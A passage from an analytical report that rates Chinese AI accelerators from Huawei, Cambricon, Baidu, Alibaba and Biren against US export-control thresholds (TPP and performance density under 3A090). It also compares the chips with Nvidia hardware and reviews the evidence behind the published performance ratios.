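The weak evidence for the 950's die size doesn't affect its classification, since every version has a TPP above 4,800.

### The borderline case of the 910B4

At Huawei's stated 280 TFLOPS, the 910B4 has a TPP of 4,480, which is 320 below the threshold for the first route into 3A090.a. Counting only the compute die's area, its performance density is 4,480 ÷ 665.61, or 6.73, so it qualifies by the second route.

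The result would change if the applicable die area exceeded about 757 square millimeters (4,480 ÷ 5.92), which is 91 more than the measured area. A second logic die could account for the difference, but an error in the photographs is unlikely to, since both dimensions would have to be more than 6 percent too small.

If the 910B4 contained an I/O die the size of Nimbus with non-planar transistors, the total area would be about 834 square millimeters and the density 5.37, which would place the chip under 3A090.b. Huawei's newer I/O dies can be larger. Wccftech reports that Kurnalsalts took apart a Kunpeng 930, a Huawei server processor, and found an I/O die of about 312 square millimeters. An I/O die of that size would reduce the 910B4's density to 4.6.

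The I/O die's process matters as much as its size. SMIC offers FinFET transistors at 14 nanometers and planar transistors at 28. A 28-nanometer I/O die would not count toward the die area used to calculate performance density, so the 910B4 would stay in 3A090.a however large that die was.

The margin of 91 square millimeters also depends on the TPP. It grows to 111 with CSET's calculated TPP of 4,596. Leaving out the vector units, at the same clock speed of 1.65 GHz, reduces the TPP to 4,325 and the margin to 65. Some documents give a clock speed of 1.5 GHz. Using that speed and leaving out the vector units would give a density of 5.91, just under the threshold even without an I/O die. But BIS uses the highest performance the manufacturer claims, so there is little reason to use these lower values instead of Huawei's 280 TFLOPS.

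The available evidence favors classifying the 910B4 under 3A090.a, but the classification should include a caveat about the I/O die. The chip is very unlikely to fall outside both 3A090.a and 3A090.b, because its performance density would have to be below 1.6, which would require 2,800 square millimeters of non-planar logic.

Density also keeps the 910B3 in 3A090.a if a rater excludes the vector units. Its TPP would fall from 5,008 to 4,719, but its density would be 7.1, which qualifies it by the second route. The chip would move to 3A090.b only if the rater also found more than 131 square millimeters of additional non-planar logic. The classification of the 1.0 GHz version of the first 910 is firmer than its narrow margin suggests, because Huawei's slides account for every die in the package.

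### What density reveals about the manufacturing process

A better manufacturing process lets a designer fit more transistors into each square millimeter, which usually raises performance density. Many other things affect density too. The 910B1 and 910B4 appear to use the same die, but their densities are 9.6 and 6.7 because they differ in clock speed and number of active cores. BIS counts the area of switched-off cores, so disabling cores lowers a chip's density even when the manufacturing process is the same.

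Comparing the two Ascend generations doesn't isolate the effect of the process either. Counting only compute dies, density fell by 14 percent between the fastest 910 and the fastest 910B, which might suggest that Huawei had to accept a worse process. Counting the 910's Nimbus I/O die as well, density rose by 17 percent, assuming the 910B has no I/O die.

Nvidia's A100, which TSMC also made on a 7-nanometer process, delivers 312 TFLOPS at FP16, for a TPP of 4,992. Its die is usually listed at 826 square millimeters, which gives a density of about 6.0. The density could not be much lower, because the largest die a manufacturer can print is about 850 square millimeters, according to Epoch AI. The 910B1's density is 59 percent higher than the A100's, or 50 percent higher if only the 910B1's matrix units count.

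This does not mean that Huawei had a better process than Nvidia. The A100 has circuits for 64-bit scientific calculations, which take up area but do not add to its highest TPP. It also runs at about 1.4 GHz, while the 910B1 needs about 1.84 GHz to reach its advertised peak. Raising the clock speed increases the calculated performance density, but it also increases power use, which the formula does not include.

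Die size is also a poor guide to the manufacturing process. The 910B has 27 square millimeters of compute die per core, compared with 14 for the 910. Tom's Hardware writes that this could be because SMIC packs transistors less tightly than TSMC or because Huawei greatly enlarged the cores, which it thinks is unlikely. But Huawei also added 160 megabytes of shared memory and may have moved the I/O circuits onto the die, so the extra area is weak evidence about SMIC's process. Even the foundry that made a die can be uncertain, since a teardown found TSMC dies in the 910C.

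A laboratory has to measure a circuit's features directly to learn about the process used to make it. One such feature is metal pitch, the distance at which the wiring repeats. SemiAnalysis measured it on a Huawei phone processor that SMIC made on N+3, its third-generation 7-nanometer process. Tom's Hardware reports a minimum pitch of 32.5 nanometers, tighter than the 36 nanometers in Panther Lake chips made on Intel's 18A process. Yet SemiAnalysis rates N+3 as 38 percent behind Intel's high-density 18A design library, so a single dimension is not enough to rank two processes.

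Transistor density is a more direct measure. Epoch AI gives 113 million transistors per square millimeter for N+3, about half the 224 million of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. Huawei uses N+3 for the 950's compute dies, but at the estimated die size, the 28-core version has a performance density of 8.5, lower than the older 910C's.

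## Rating accelerators from other Chinese companies

Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips in 2025, roughly half of the 1.65 million cards from all Chinese vendors. The count comes from the market research firm IDC, as reported in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*. T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, came second with about 265,000 cards, or 16 percent. Kunlunxin, which belongs to Baidu, and Cambricon, an independent designer, each shipped about 116,000, or 7 percent. Hygon had 5 percent, MetaX 4 percent and Iluvatar CoreX 3 percent. Other vendors, including Moore Threads, Biren and Enflame, made up the remaining 9 percent or so.

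Analysts rate these chips the same way as the Ascend line, but often with less information than Huawei's documents provide. For several of them, analysts rely on a single throughput figure or a comparison with an Nvidia chip. They can calculate a TPP from a comparison only if it refers to peak dense throughput.

### Cambricon's Siyuan 590

The Siyuan 590 is Cambricon's most advanced chip in volume production. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that it has 80 percent of the performance of Nvidia's A100. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992, so the 590's would be about 3,994. McGuire appears to mean peak throughput, because he calculates that 300,000 of these chips would have 12 percent of the computing power of 800,000 Ascend 910Cs, and a TPP of 3,994 gives the same result.

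At that TPP, the 590 falls under 3A090.a if its applicable die area is about 675 square millimeters or less (3,994 ÷ 5.92), and under 3A090.b if the area is between that and about 2,500 square millimeters. Neither paragraph would cover a chip with a larger area, but reaching that size would take nearly three dies of the largest size a manufacturer can print. A die the size of the 910B's would give a density of 6.0, barely enough for 3A090.a, while one the size of the A100's would give 4.8. Without a measured area, a rater can say that the 590 meets one of the two definitions but not which one.

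We lack an official throughput figure for Cambricon's 590. Slides from ZOMI Course, a Chinese online course, compare Cambricon's training chips with the A100 but list the 590's throughput as still to come. They list the older Siyuan 290 at 512 TOPS for 8-bit integers and 256 TOPS for 16-bit integers, both of which give a TPP of 4,096. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) estimates that the 590 performs 15 to 20 percent better than the 290, which would put its TPP between 4,710 and 4,915. That range includes the 4,800 threshold. Even at 4,710, the chip would fall under 3A090.a unless its die area exceeded 796 square millimeters.

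McGuire's figure would make the 590 slightly slower than its predecessor, which is odd because TrendForce says Cambricon added compute units. The difference between integer and floating-point performance may explain this. ZOMI Course lists Cambricon's Siyuan 370-X8 at 128 TOPS for 16-bit integers but only 96 TFLOPS at FP16. If the 590 has the same ratio and McGuire's 80 percent refers to FP16, its integer performance would give a TPP of about 5,325. BIS uses the highest value at any precision, so the chip would exceed the 4,800 threshold and its die area would no longer matter. This is a guess based on an older design, but it shows how an FP16 comparison can put a chip on the wrong side of the threshold.

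TrendForce's estimate, on the other hand, may overstate TPP, because it attributes part of the improvement to better memory, which does not raise TPP. In *国产算力芯片中军，迎接智算时代历史机遇*, a brokerage report on Cambricon, Huang (2025) describes the 590's overall performance as close to the A100's. That doesn't establish whether the 590 reaches 4,800 TPP either, since a chip only 4 percent slower than the A100 would fall below that level.

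3A090.a seems the more likely classification, because 3A090.b requires both a low TPP and a large die. The die may well be large, though. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that only about 20 percent of Cambricon's largest dies work. Large dies are more likely to contain a defect, but a rater can't calculate the die's area from the yield without knowing how common defects are.

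The ZOMI Course slides list dimensions of 102 by 165 millimeters beside the 290's manufacturing process. These must be the dimensions of the module that holds the chip, because a die that size would have an area of 16,830 square millimeters, about 20 times that of the largest printable die. Using that area would give a performance density of 0.24, and the 290 would seem to fall outside the controls. The slides also assign the 590 to TSMC's 7-nanometer process, whereas TrendForce thinks SMIC makes it on N+2, its second-generation 7-nanometer process. Both processes use non-planar transistors, so the full die area counts either way.

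Cambricon's next chip, the Siyuan 690, is easier to classify, although the evidence for it is worse. Huang expects it to double the 590's performance, which implies a TPP of roughly 8,000 to 10,000. The Chinese news site Huanqiu relays an unattributed claim that it comes close to the H100, which has a TPP of nearly 16,000. Both estimates are well above the 4,800 threshold. Even if McGuire's low figure for the 590 is right, the 690 would reach the threshold by improving on it by only about 20 percent. In December 2025, TrendForce reported that the chip was still in testing and that mass production might slip to the second half of 2026.

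### Baidu's Kunlun chips

Baidu's current chip is the Kunlunxin P800. TechInsights' *Baidu Kunlunxin P800 AI Accelerator Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2026) lists it at 345 TFLOPS at FP16, for a TPP of 5,520. TechInsights took the die from a P800 card, but opening a chip does not reveal its throughput, so the throughput figure probably comes from Baidu.

The P800 is 15 percent above the threshold, a comfortable margin unless Baidu counted sparse operations. In that case, the dense figure would be about 173 TFLOPS, the TPP would be 2,760, and the classification would depend on die area. Sparse counting seems unlikely because TechInsights considers the P800 comparable to the A100, which has a dense peak of 312 TFLOPS, and the Ascend 910B, which has a dense peak of 280 to 400 TFLOPS.

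The classification of Baidu's previous-generation chip, the Kunlun II, depends on its die area. According to TechInsights' *Baidu Kunlun II A2S1CAXGA SoC Packaging Quick Look Analysis*, the chip reaches 128 TFLOPS at FP16 and has a single die made by TSMC. With a TPP of 2,048, it is covered by 3A090.a if the die measures 346 square millimeters or less, by 3A090.b if the die is larger than that but no more than 640 square millimeters, and by neither if the die is larger than 640.

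Baidu plans two newer chips, the M100 for 2026 and the M300 for 2027. The Tom's Hardware article *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction* says Baidu has suggested that clusters built from them could perform 50 percent better than the last generation. This figure isn't enough to rate a single chip, because a cluster can also improve by having more chips or faster connections.

### Alibaba's Zhenwu 810E

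T-Head published product information for the Zhenwu 810E in January 2026. *T-Head Unveils Specs of Its AI Chip* (Chen, 2026) reports 96 gigabytes of HBM2e memory and 700 GB/s of bandwidth between chips, but neither figure is used to calculate TPP. *Alibaba's T-Head unveils self-developed AI chip Zhenwu 810E* (TechNode, 2026) cites unnamed industry insiders who say that the chip performs on par with Nvidia's H20 and that some upgraded versions surpass the A100.

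The Zhenwu 810E has been compared to both the H20 and the A100, which differ widely in TPP. The H20 is a version of the H200 that Nvidia weakened for sale in China. McGuire says the H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power, so the H20's TPP can't be much above 2,600. The A100's TPP is almost twice that. Depending on the version and its die area, the Zhenwu 810E could fall under 3A090.a, 3A090.b or possibly neither.

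It is also unclear whether the insiders meant peak throughput. Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic much more than its memory, and McGuire notes that memory bandwidth often matters more than TPP for running a finished model, so a chip could match the H20 at that task with a quite different TPP. Semiconductor Engineering's *China GenAI* also likens T-Head's chip to the H20 and cites the South China Morning Post. Such opinions add little because they may rely on the same insiders.

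Even the published figures are easy to misread. Tom's Hardware lists the 700 GB/s figure as memory bandwidth, but TrendForce, citing T-Head's website, lists it as the speed of the connections between chips. Memory bandwidth that low would be surprising, since the 910B has 1,600 GB/s with 64 gigabytes of memory.

### Biren's BR100

Biren described its BR100 in more detail than most designers do. Hong and Xu's Hot Chips presentation, *壁仞 BR100 GPGPU* (2022), lists peaks of 1,024 TFLOPS at BF16 and 2,048 TOPS at INT8. Either figure gives a TPP of 16,384, slightly more than the H100's.

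The architecture slides give enough detail to check Biren's figure. The chip has 32 clusters of 16 matrix units, each of which does 1,024 multiply-accumulate steps per cycle at BF16. Counting two operations per step gives 32 × 16 × 1,024 × 2, or about 1.05 million operations per cycle. At 1 GHz, the clock speed assumed in SemiAnalysis' *How China’s Biren Is Attempting To Evade US Sanctions*, that comes to 1,049 TFLOPS, within 3 percent of Biren's figure. As with Huawei, this shows only that the figures are consistent. In Biren's own tests, the BR100 was on average about 2.6 times as fast as an A100, compared with 3.3 times based on their specifications.

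Hong and Xu put the BR100's area at 1,074 square millimeters, which gives a performance density of 15.3. ServeTheHome's *Biren BR100 GPU for Datacenter Compute and AI Workloads*, written during the talk, says it sounded as if each of the two compute dies measured 477 square millimeters. Together they would total 954 square millimeters, which would raise the density to 17.2. The difference has no legal effect because the chip's TPP is high enough on its own. Die area also makes no legal difference for the BR104, which has one of these dies and reaches 512 TFLOPS, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Biren's New GPUs Have 77 Billion Transistors*.

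### The ratings side by side

The classifications below follow the current thresholds, and the last column grades the evidence for throughput.

| Chip | Throughput and source | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Classification | Evidence |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Cambricon Siyuan 290 | 512 TOPS, INT8 (ZOMI Course) | 4,096 | Unknown | 3A090.a up to 692 mm², then b | Course slides |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 80% of an A100 (McGuire) | 3,994 | Unknown | 3A090.a up to 675 mm², then b | Analyst's estimate |
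| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 15–20% above the 290 (TrendForce) | 4,710–4,915 | Unknown | Probably 3A090.a | Analyst's estimate |
| Cambricon Siyuan 690 | Twice the 590 (Huang) to nearly an H100 (Huanqiu) | 8,000–15,800 | Unknown | 3A090.a | Analyst's guess and press rumor |
| Baidu Kunlun II | 128 TFLOPS, FP16 (TechInsights) | 2,048 | Unknown | 3A090.a, b or neither | Teardown firm |
| Baidu Kunlunxin P800 | 345 TFLOPS, FP16 (TechInsights) | 5,520 | Unknown | 3A090.a | Teardown firm |
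| Alibaba Zhenwu 810E | Level with an H20 to above an A100 (TechNode) | About 2,600 to over 4,992 | Unknown | Undetermined | Press report, unnamed insiders |
| Biren BR104 | 512 TFLOPS, BF16 (Tom's Hardware) | 8,192 | 477 | 3A090.a | Press report |
| Biren BR100 | 1,024 TFLOPS, BF16 (Hong and Xu) | 16,384 | 1,074 | 3A090.a | Company document |

The best evidence is for the oldest of the high-performance designs, which Biren presented before the United States had any TPP threshold. The evidence for the 2026 products is mostly comparisons and rumors.

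The table omits Hygon, Moore Threads, MetaX and Enflame. Rating their chips requires throughput figures from data sheets or stock-market prospectuses. General claims that a chip is comparable to Nvidia's are not enough.

### How much a Huawei-only comparison omits

A comparison limited to Huawei leaves out half of the cards that Chinese vendors shipped in 2025, but probably less than half of the computing power. If every Cambricon card had a TPP of 3,994, every Kunlunxin card 5,520 and every T-Head card between 2,600 and 5,000, the three companies' shipments would total about 1.8 to 2.4 billion TPP.

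Huawei's total depends on its mix of chips. Its 812,000 chips would come to about 9.8 billion TPP if all were 910Cs and about 4.1 billion if all were 910B3s. The three companies would therefore add between 18 and 60 percent to Huawei's computing power. These bounds are rough, since some of the cards were surely older or smaller products, and they exclude about 340,000 cards from other Chinese vendors.

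Cambricon's contribution is easy to overstate. McGuire puts it at 12 percent of Huawei's total by assuming 300,000 flagship chips, but that was a target for 2026. IDC counted 116,000 for 2025, which would be under 5 percent on McGuire's other assumptions. Epoch AI estimates Cambricon's volumes from its revenue and its 2025 annual report, which gives the units produced and sold across all product lines. This is a better basis than press reports of targets, though the report's total combines flagship and small chips.

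Bloomberg reported that Cambricon aimed to deliver about 500,000 accelerators in 2026, including up to 300,000 Siyuan 590s and 690s. TrendForce doubts it can, because at least seven Chinese designers, including Huawei's HiSilicon, depend on SMIC's N+2 process. Competition for memory, which also affects Huawei's output, is another obstacle.

Huawei's share is less uncertain than the size of the market. The research firm DIGITIMES forecasts that Chinese vendors will ship 2.123 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2026, up 136 percent, with Huawei taking more than half of the domestic market. That growth rate implies about 900,000 such chips in 2025, far fewer than IDC's 1.65 million cards. DIGITIMES may exclude weaker cards that IDC includes, but both firms put Huawei's share at about half.

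Shipments by Chinese vendors do not measure Chinese manufacturing. The P800 comes in two interchangeable packages, one made in China and the other by Samsung, according to TechInsights' *Baidu Kunlunxin P800 AI Accelerator Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2026).

### Chips slowed down for a foreign foundry

Some Chinese companies have deliberately weakened chips to stay under the US thresholds, so that TSMC could continue to make them.

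Biren's case is the best documented. The October 2022 rules restricted a chip only if it had both a performance score of 4,800 or more, calculated much like TPP, and a transfer rate of 600 GB/s or more to and from other chips, not counting memory. According to SemiAnalysis, the BR100 reached 640 GB/s through eight of Biren's own links, which together carried 512 GB/s, and a standard connection to the server, which carried another 128 GB/s. Biren reduced the number of links to seven, which lowered the total to 576 GB/s.

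The documented change cut the chip's transfer rate by 10 percent without a matching cut in peak throughput, although some press accounts say that Biren slowed the processor. The smaller BR104 needed no change because its transfer rate, counted the same way, was 384 GB/s, which put it outside the 2022 restriction despite a TPP of 8,192.

There is good evidence that Biren changed its specifications. Fudzilla's *Chinese designers throttle chips to escape US controls* says that the slower figure appeared on Biren's website and cites a calculation by the research group Bernstein that agrees with SemiAnalysis's. It is much less clear whether the change satisfied TSMC. On October 22, Taipei Times (2022) reported that TSMC and Biren had reviewed the designs and concluded that the restriction did not apply. eeNews Europe's *Chip war sees TSMC stop work on Chinese AI chip* then relayed a Bloomberg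 report that TSMC had reached no conclusion and had stopped production while it checked. TechNode's *Alibaba and Biren slow chip performance to bypass US sanctions* (2022) says that by November TSMC had suspended its work with Biren, which hoped the redesign would get that work resumed.

TSMC had reason to be careful, since a Biren engineer told the Financial Times that there were several ways to calculate the transfer rate. SemiAnalysis points out that the BR100's two dies exchange data at 896 GB/s, so the chip would have exceeded the limit if BIS treated each die as a separate circuit. It adds that the US government could not verify that Biren had disabled the eighth link. Alibaba faced a similar problem with a 5-nanometer T-Head processor, and Fudzilla says the changes Alibaba was considering could have required another test production run.

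A year later BIS dropped the transfer rate as a criterion. Under the present rule the modified BR100 has a TPP of 16,384, more than three times the threshold for 3A090.a. Biren had disabled a link, which apparently made the chip unrestricted, but the rule change made it restricted again.

The evidence for MetaX and Enflame is thinner. Potkin's Reuters article, *Chinese AI chip firms downgrading designs to secure TSMC production, sources say* (2024), reports that both companies submitted weaker designs to TSMC in late 2023, after BIS adopted the present thresholds. She cites two unnamed people, who said that MetaX's weaker chip is the C280 and that its best chip, the C500, had sold out in China. Neither company commented. Bloomberg Law's *China AI Chipmakers Downgrade Designs to Keep TSMC Access* (2024) summarizes the Reuters article, so it is not independent confirmation.

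Potkin gives no throughput for either design, so neither can be rated, but the thresholds show what a designer could have aimed for. A data-center chip with a TPP just under 2,400 is outside both paragraphs if its applicable die area is more than about 750 square millimeters, because its performance density is then below 3.2. A company that wants the most performance without a license would therefore choose a large, slow chip. The chip's TPP would be close to 2,400 even if the company's engineers could have designed one several times faster.

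The H20 illustrates the same effect at Nvidia. Its TPP is less than a sixth of the H200's, but that gap does not reflect what Nvidia can design. Including the C280 or a similar chip in a chart of Chinese progress would be a mistake, because the chart could show a decline after 2023 that resulted from the thresholds. Critics or supporters of the controls might read that decline as a loss of skill.

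Chips made at SMIC are better evidence of what Chinese companies can achieve, since their designers have less reason to stay under a US threshold. TrendForce lists MetaX, Biren, T-Head and Kunlunxin among the companies that now rely on SMIC's N+2 process for their high-end products. These chips' ratings still depend on both the designer's skill and the limits of SMIC's process. A company that moved from TSMC to SMIC may also have had to redesign its chip for reasons unrelated to the thresholds.

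## Comparing Ascend ratings with US chips and with measured performance

Nvidia's B300 has 6.7 times the peak throughput of the fastest Ascend 950DT at FP4, 4.4 times at FP8 and twice the memory bandwidth. Any single figure for the gap between Huawei and Nvidia therefore depends on which measure is used, and often on which Ascend chip is chosen to represent Huawei.

### The gap at each precision

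The table gives dense throughput in TFLOPS (TOPS for INT8) and memory bandwidth in terabytes per second. The Ascend ranges cover versions with different numbers of active cores.

| Chip | FP16 | 8-bit | FP4 | Memory bandwidth | TPP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ascend 910C | 752 | 1,504 (INT8) | None | 3.2 | 12,032 |
| Ascend 950PR | 425–486 | 804–919 | 1,560–1,783 | 1.4–1.6 | 6,800–7,775 |
| Ascend 950DT | 425–547 | 804–1,034 | 1,560–2,007 | 4.0 | 6,800–8,752 |
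| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | None | 3.35 | 15,832 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 1,979 | None | 4.8 | 15,832 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 8 | 54,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 22 | 140,000 |

The Ascend throughput values come from Huawei's papers and specifications, and most of the Ascend bandwidths come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. Epoch AI gives the H100's throughput and the FP4 peaks and bandwidths of the B300 and Rubin. The other Nvidia figures are commonly listed values, rounded.

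The 910C has 76 percent of the H100's throughput at 16 and 8 bits and almost the same memory bandwidth. The fastest 950DT has a little over half the H100's throughput but more bandwidth. Rubin has about 7 times the throughput of that 950DT at FP16, 17 times at FP8 or FP4, and 5.5 times the bandwidth.

Some versions of the 910C may be slightly faster than the table shows. *Ascend to Science* (2026), a paper on using AI chips for scientific computing, lists 25 matrix cores per die, one more than in Huawei's CloudMatrix384 paper, and 378.9 TFLOPS per die. The TFLOPS figure looks like a calculated peak, since 25 cores doing 8,192 operations per cycle at 1.85 GHz give exactly this number. Including the vector units, as Huawei does in its own figures, brings the two dies to about 805 TFLOPS. The "up to 800" in press reports may therefore describe a real version with 50 cores across the two dies,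 which would have 81 percent of the H100's peak.

Which column matters depends on the work. When a language model processes a prompt, a stage called prefill, it handles many tokens at once, and arithmetic speed usually limits performance. When it generates its answer, a stage called decode, it has to read its weights from memory repeatedly, so memory bandwidth is usually the limit. Training needs plenty of both.

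The B300's lead over the 950DT is smaller per dollar than per chip. Epoch AI assumes $20,000 for a 950DT, which has no authoritative price, and about $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much FP4 throughput per dollar as the 950DT and the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

### Where the headline ratios come from

In December 2025, McGuire estimated that the best US chips had about five times the TPP of Huawei's best, and he expected the gap to grow to 17 times by the second half of 2027. He doesn't state the numerical precision used for either ratio, but it can be inferred by working backward from each one.

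The fivefold ratio depends on rating Nvidia's chip at FP4. At FP4 the B300's TPP is 4.5 times the 910C's, or 5.0 times with the 15 PFLOPS that Nvidia lists for the version in its GB300 racks. At FP8 the ratio would be only about three. The 910C has no FP4 mode, so its rating must come from 16-bit or INT8 arithmetic. Comparing the chips at different precisions follows the BIS method, which uses each chip's highest TPP. But it is hard to reconcile with McGuire's remark that an analysis based on TPP leaves out the benefits of FP8 and FP4. The remark is true of the H100, whose TPP is the same at 16 and 8 bits, but a third of the B300's TPP comes from its extra speed at FP4.

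Two comparisons produce the ratio of 17. Nvidia lists Rubin at 50 PFLOPS for FP4 inference and 35 for FP4 training. The inference figure gives a TPP of 200,000, about 17 times the 910C's. Rubin's TPP would also be about 17 times the 950's roadmap rating of 8,000 if it were near 136,000, which is equivalent to 34 PFLOPS at FP4.

McGuire's production forecast fits the second comparison better. In his high scenario, Huawei makes four million 950s in 2027, totaling 32 billion TPP, which he puts at 2 percent of Nvidia's output. Nvidia's 10.125 million chips would then average about 158,000 TPP. He assumes a fifth of them will be Rubin's successor. If the successor is twice as fast as Rubin, a Rubin rating of 136,000 gives an Nvidia average of 163,000 and a Huawei share of 1.9 percent, while a rating of 200,000 gives an average of 240,000 and a share of 1.3 percent.

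Huawei's own marketing leads to the same number. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a September 2025 keynote for Huawei, Xu (2025) said that a system of 8,192 Ascend 950DTs would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's coming Rubin rack. That rack holds 72 chips, which Nvidia then counted as 144 dies. Huawei would use 114 times as many chips for 6.7 times the computing power, so one Rubin chip would equal 17 of Huawei's.

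If this reading is right, the rise from five to 17 overstates how fast Nvidia's lead is growing, because the first ratio uses the 910C and the second uses the weaker 950. If both ratios used the 910C, the increase would be from about five to about 11.

Epoch AI's ratios are simpler because they compare both companies' chips at FP4. The B300's 13.5 PFLOPS is 6.75 times the 950's 2 PFLOPS, and the forecast ratio of roughly 17.5 for 2027 matches Rubin's 35 PFLOPS divided by the same 2. Both ratios use the roadmap figure for the 950. With the 28-core version's 1.56 PFLOPS, they would be 8.7 and 22.

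### How the September 2026 roadmap changes the forecast

Rubin's 17.5-times lead assumes that Huawei's best chip in 2027 is still the 950. On September 17, 2026, Huawei announced that the Ascend 960, with doubled performance, would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early (City News Service, *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*, 2026). Tom's Hardware lists the first version, the 960DT, at 4 PFLOPS at FP4, which cuts Rubin's lead to 8.75 times. The 960PR, due in the third quarter, has a target of 8 PFLOPS at FP4, which would cut the lead to 4.4 times.

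The 960PR improves only 4-bit performance. Both versions have a target of 2 PFLOPS at FP8, where Rubin's rating would be 8.75 times as high. Using Nvidia's higher inference figure of 50 PFLOPS raises the FP4 ratios to 12.5 for the 960DT and 6.25 for the 960PR.

There are reasons not to replace 17.5 with 8.75 yet. A finished chip may not be on sale in quantity, and Wallstreetcn's *华为全联接大会* (2026) reports that the large systems built from the 960 will not follow until the third and fourth quarters of 2027. The first 950 product also missed its FP4 target by 22 percent, and the same shortfall in the 960DT would make Rubin 11 times as fast as the 960DT. For much of 2027, 17.5 may therefore still be the right figure for the chips most Huawei customers can get, though not for the best chip Huawei expects to have.

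The new roadmap also shows that TPP can rise while 8-bit performance falls. Huawei lowered the 970's FP8 target from 4 to 3.6 PFLOPS but raised its FP4 target from 8 to 14 PFLOPS. The higher FP4 target raised the chip's TPP from 32,000 to 56,000, slightly above the B300's.

### Why the 950 rates below the 910C

Huawei's 2026 chips have a lower TPP than the 910C. The roadmap rating of 8,000 is a third lower, and the listed versions are 27 to 43 percent lower.

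McGuire thinks the drop could mean Huawei is struggling to produce advanced chips in China. He adds that TSMC may have made the vast majority of 910B and 910C dies, and SMIC few or none. Epoch AI attributes the drop to the 950's smaller compute dies, which it thinks Huawei chose to improve yield.

These explanations are largely compatible. Epoch AI also expects the 950 to depend much more on SMIC than the 910C did, and considers large dies especially costly on SMIC's less mature process. Huawei would have less reason to shrink its dies if large ones were cheap to make. But the smaller chip may have been a sensible way to get more computing power from each wafer, and the TPP of one chip can't show whether it was.

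The 910C and the 950 have similar estimated performance densities, so the drop doesn't suggest that Huawei gets much less performance from the same amount of silicon. With as much compute silicon as the 910C, the 950 would have a TPP between about 11,300 and 14,600. Huawei also used some of the 950's smaller area for features that add little to TPP. One is hardware for SIMT, the programming model on which Nvidia's CUDA software is built. This hardware should make the chip easier to program.

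Epoch AI nevertheless calls the 950 Huawei's most powerful chip, which is true only for some kinds of work. By Epoch's own measure of computing power, which divides a chip's throughput by the H100's, the 950 counts as 0.51 of an H100 and the 910C as at least 0.76.

At FP16 the 910C is 37 percent faster than even the 36-core 950DT. At 8 bits, which chip is faster depends on the format. The 910C has no native FP8 but can run INT8. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* compared an INT8 version of the model DeepSeek-R1 on these chips with DeepSeek's official service. The INT8 version scored at most 0.73 points lower on any of 16 benchmarks, so INT8 was a good substitute for FP8 for this model, and with INT8 the 910C is still faster than the 950DT.

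Training in FP8 is different because floating-point formats cover a much wider range of magnitudes than integers of the same length, which helps with the very small values that occur in training. A developer who needs that range would probably use 16-bit arithmetic on the 910C, at 752 TFLOPS, but could use FP8 on the 950, at 804 to 1,034 TFLOPS. The 950 is also up to a third faster at FP4 than the 910C is at INT8.

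Using fewer bits per weight also saves memory bandwidth. At 4 TB/s, a 950DT can read 8 trillion 4-bit weights per second, while a 910C at 3.2 TB/s can read 3.2 trillion 8-bit weights. For a model that works well with 4-bit weights, the 950DT might decode up to 2.5 times as fast despite its lower TPP. The 950PR, at 1.6 TB/s, would match the 910C. Huawei intends the 950PR for prefill, which depends less on memory bandwidth.

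### How analysts count years behind

Analysts can express a gap in years by finding the Nvidia chip that performs about as well as a given Ascend chip and subtracting the release dates. Epoch AI notes that the 950DT has roughly half the H100's FP8 throughput and comparable memory bandwidth. The H100 began shipping in 2022, so Epoch AI puts Huawei four years behind Nvidia.

The Ascend 950's roadmap TPP of 8,000 is about half the H100's but higher than that of the A100, which came out in 2020. Strictly, this puts the 950 four to six years behind Nvidia. The 950DT has more memory bandwidth than the H100 but less than the H200 of 2024, so by that measure the lag is two to four years.

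Forecasts of the lag are just as sensitive to the metric used. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030, partly because the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, would be the first Ascend chip to come close to the B200, which arrived in late 2024. On the September roadmap, the 970 would slightly exceed the newer B300 at FP4 but still trail the B200 at FP8. In memory bandwidth, the lag would be little more than two years, because the 960DT would offer 9.6 TB/s in early 2027, compared with the B200's 8 TB/s.

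McGuire uses the H200 as a milestone and expected Huawei to pass it in both TPP and bandwidth with the 960, in late 2027 at the earliest. Huawei's new date is three quarters earlier. But the 960DT's target TPP of 16,000 is only 1 percent above the H200's, so even a small shortfall would mean missing the milestone.

### The claim that a 910C reaches 60 percent of an H100

All of these comparisons use peak throughput. The best-known claim about actual performance is that DeepSeek found the 910C to be 60 percent as fast as an H100. It seems to come from February 2025 press reports about inference, which were based on remarks attributed to DeepSeek researchers. Writers who repeat it generally give no model, precision or batch size, so nobody can rerun the test to check it.

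The claim has also changed in the retelling. McGuire words it in three ways in a single article:

- The 910C performs 60 percent as well as the H100.
- The H100 is 60 percent better than the 910C, which would put the 910C at 62.5 percent.
- The 910C performs 60 percent as well as the H200, despite having 80 percent of its TPP.

The choice of Nvidia chip matters far more than the difference between 60 and 62.5 percent. The H200 has the same peak throughput as the H100 but over 40 percent more memory bandwidth, so a 910C that reached 60 percent of an H200's performance in a decode test could come much closer to matching an H100. McGuire also uses the figure as evidence about training, but an inference result shows little about how a chip performs in long training runs.

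If the claim is accurate for some workload, the 910C achieved a share of its rated throughput about 79 percent as large as the H100's (60 ÷ 76). That is plausible for early software, but it doesn't justify applying a fixed discount to every Ascend rating.

### Measured inference

Huawei's CloudMatrix384 paper, written with the cloud company SiliconFlow, has the most detailed published results for the 910C. It compares its results for DeepSeek-R1 in INT8 with published figures for SGLang, an open-source inference program, on the H100.

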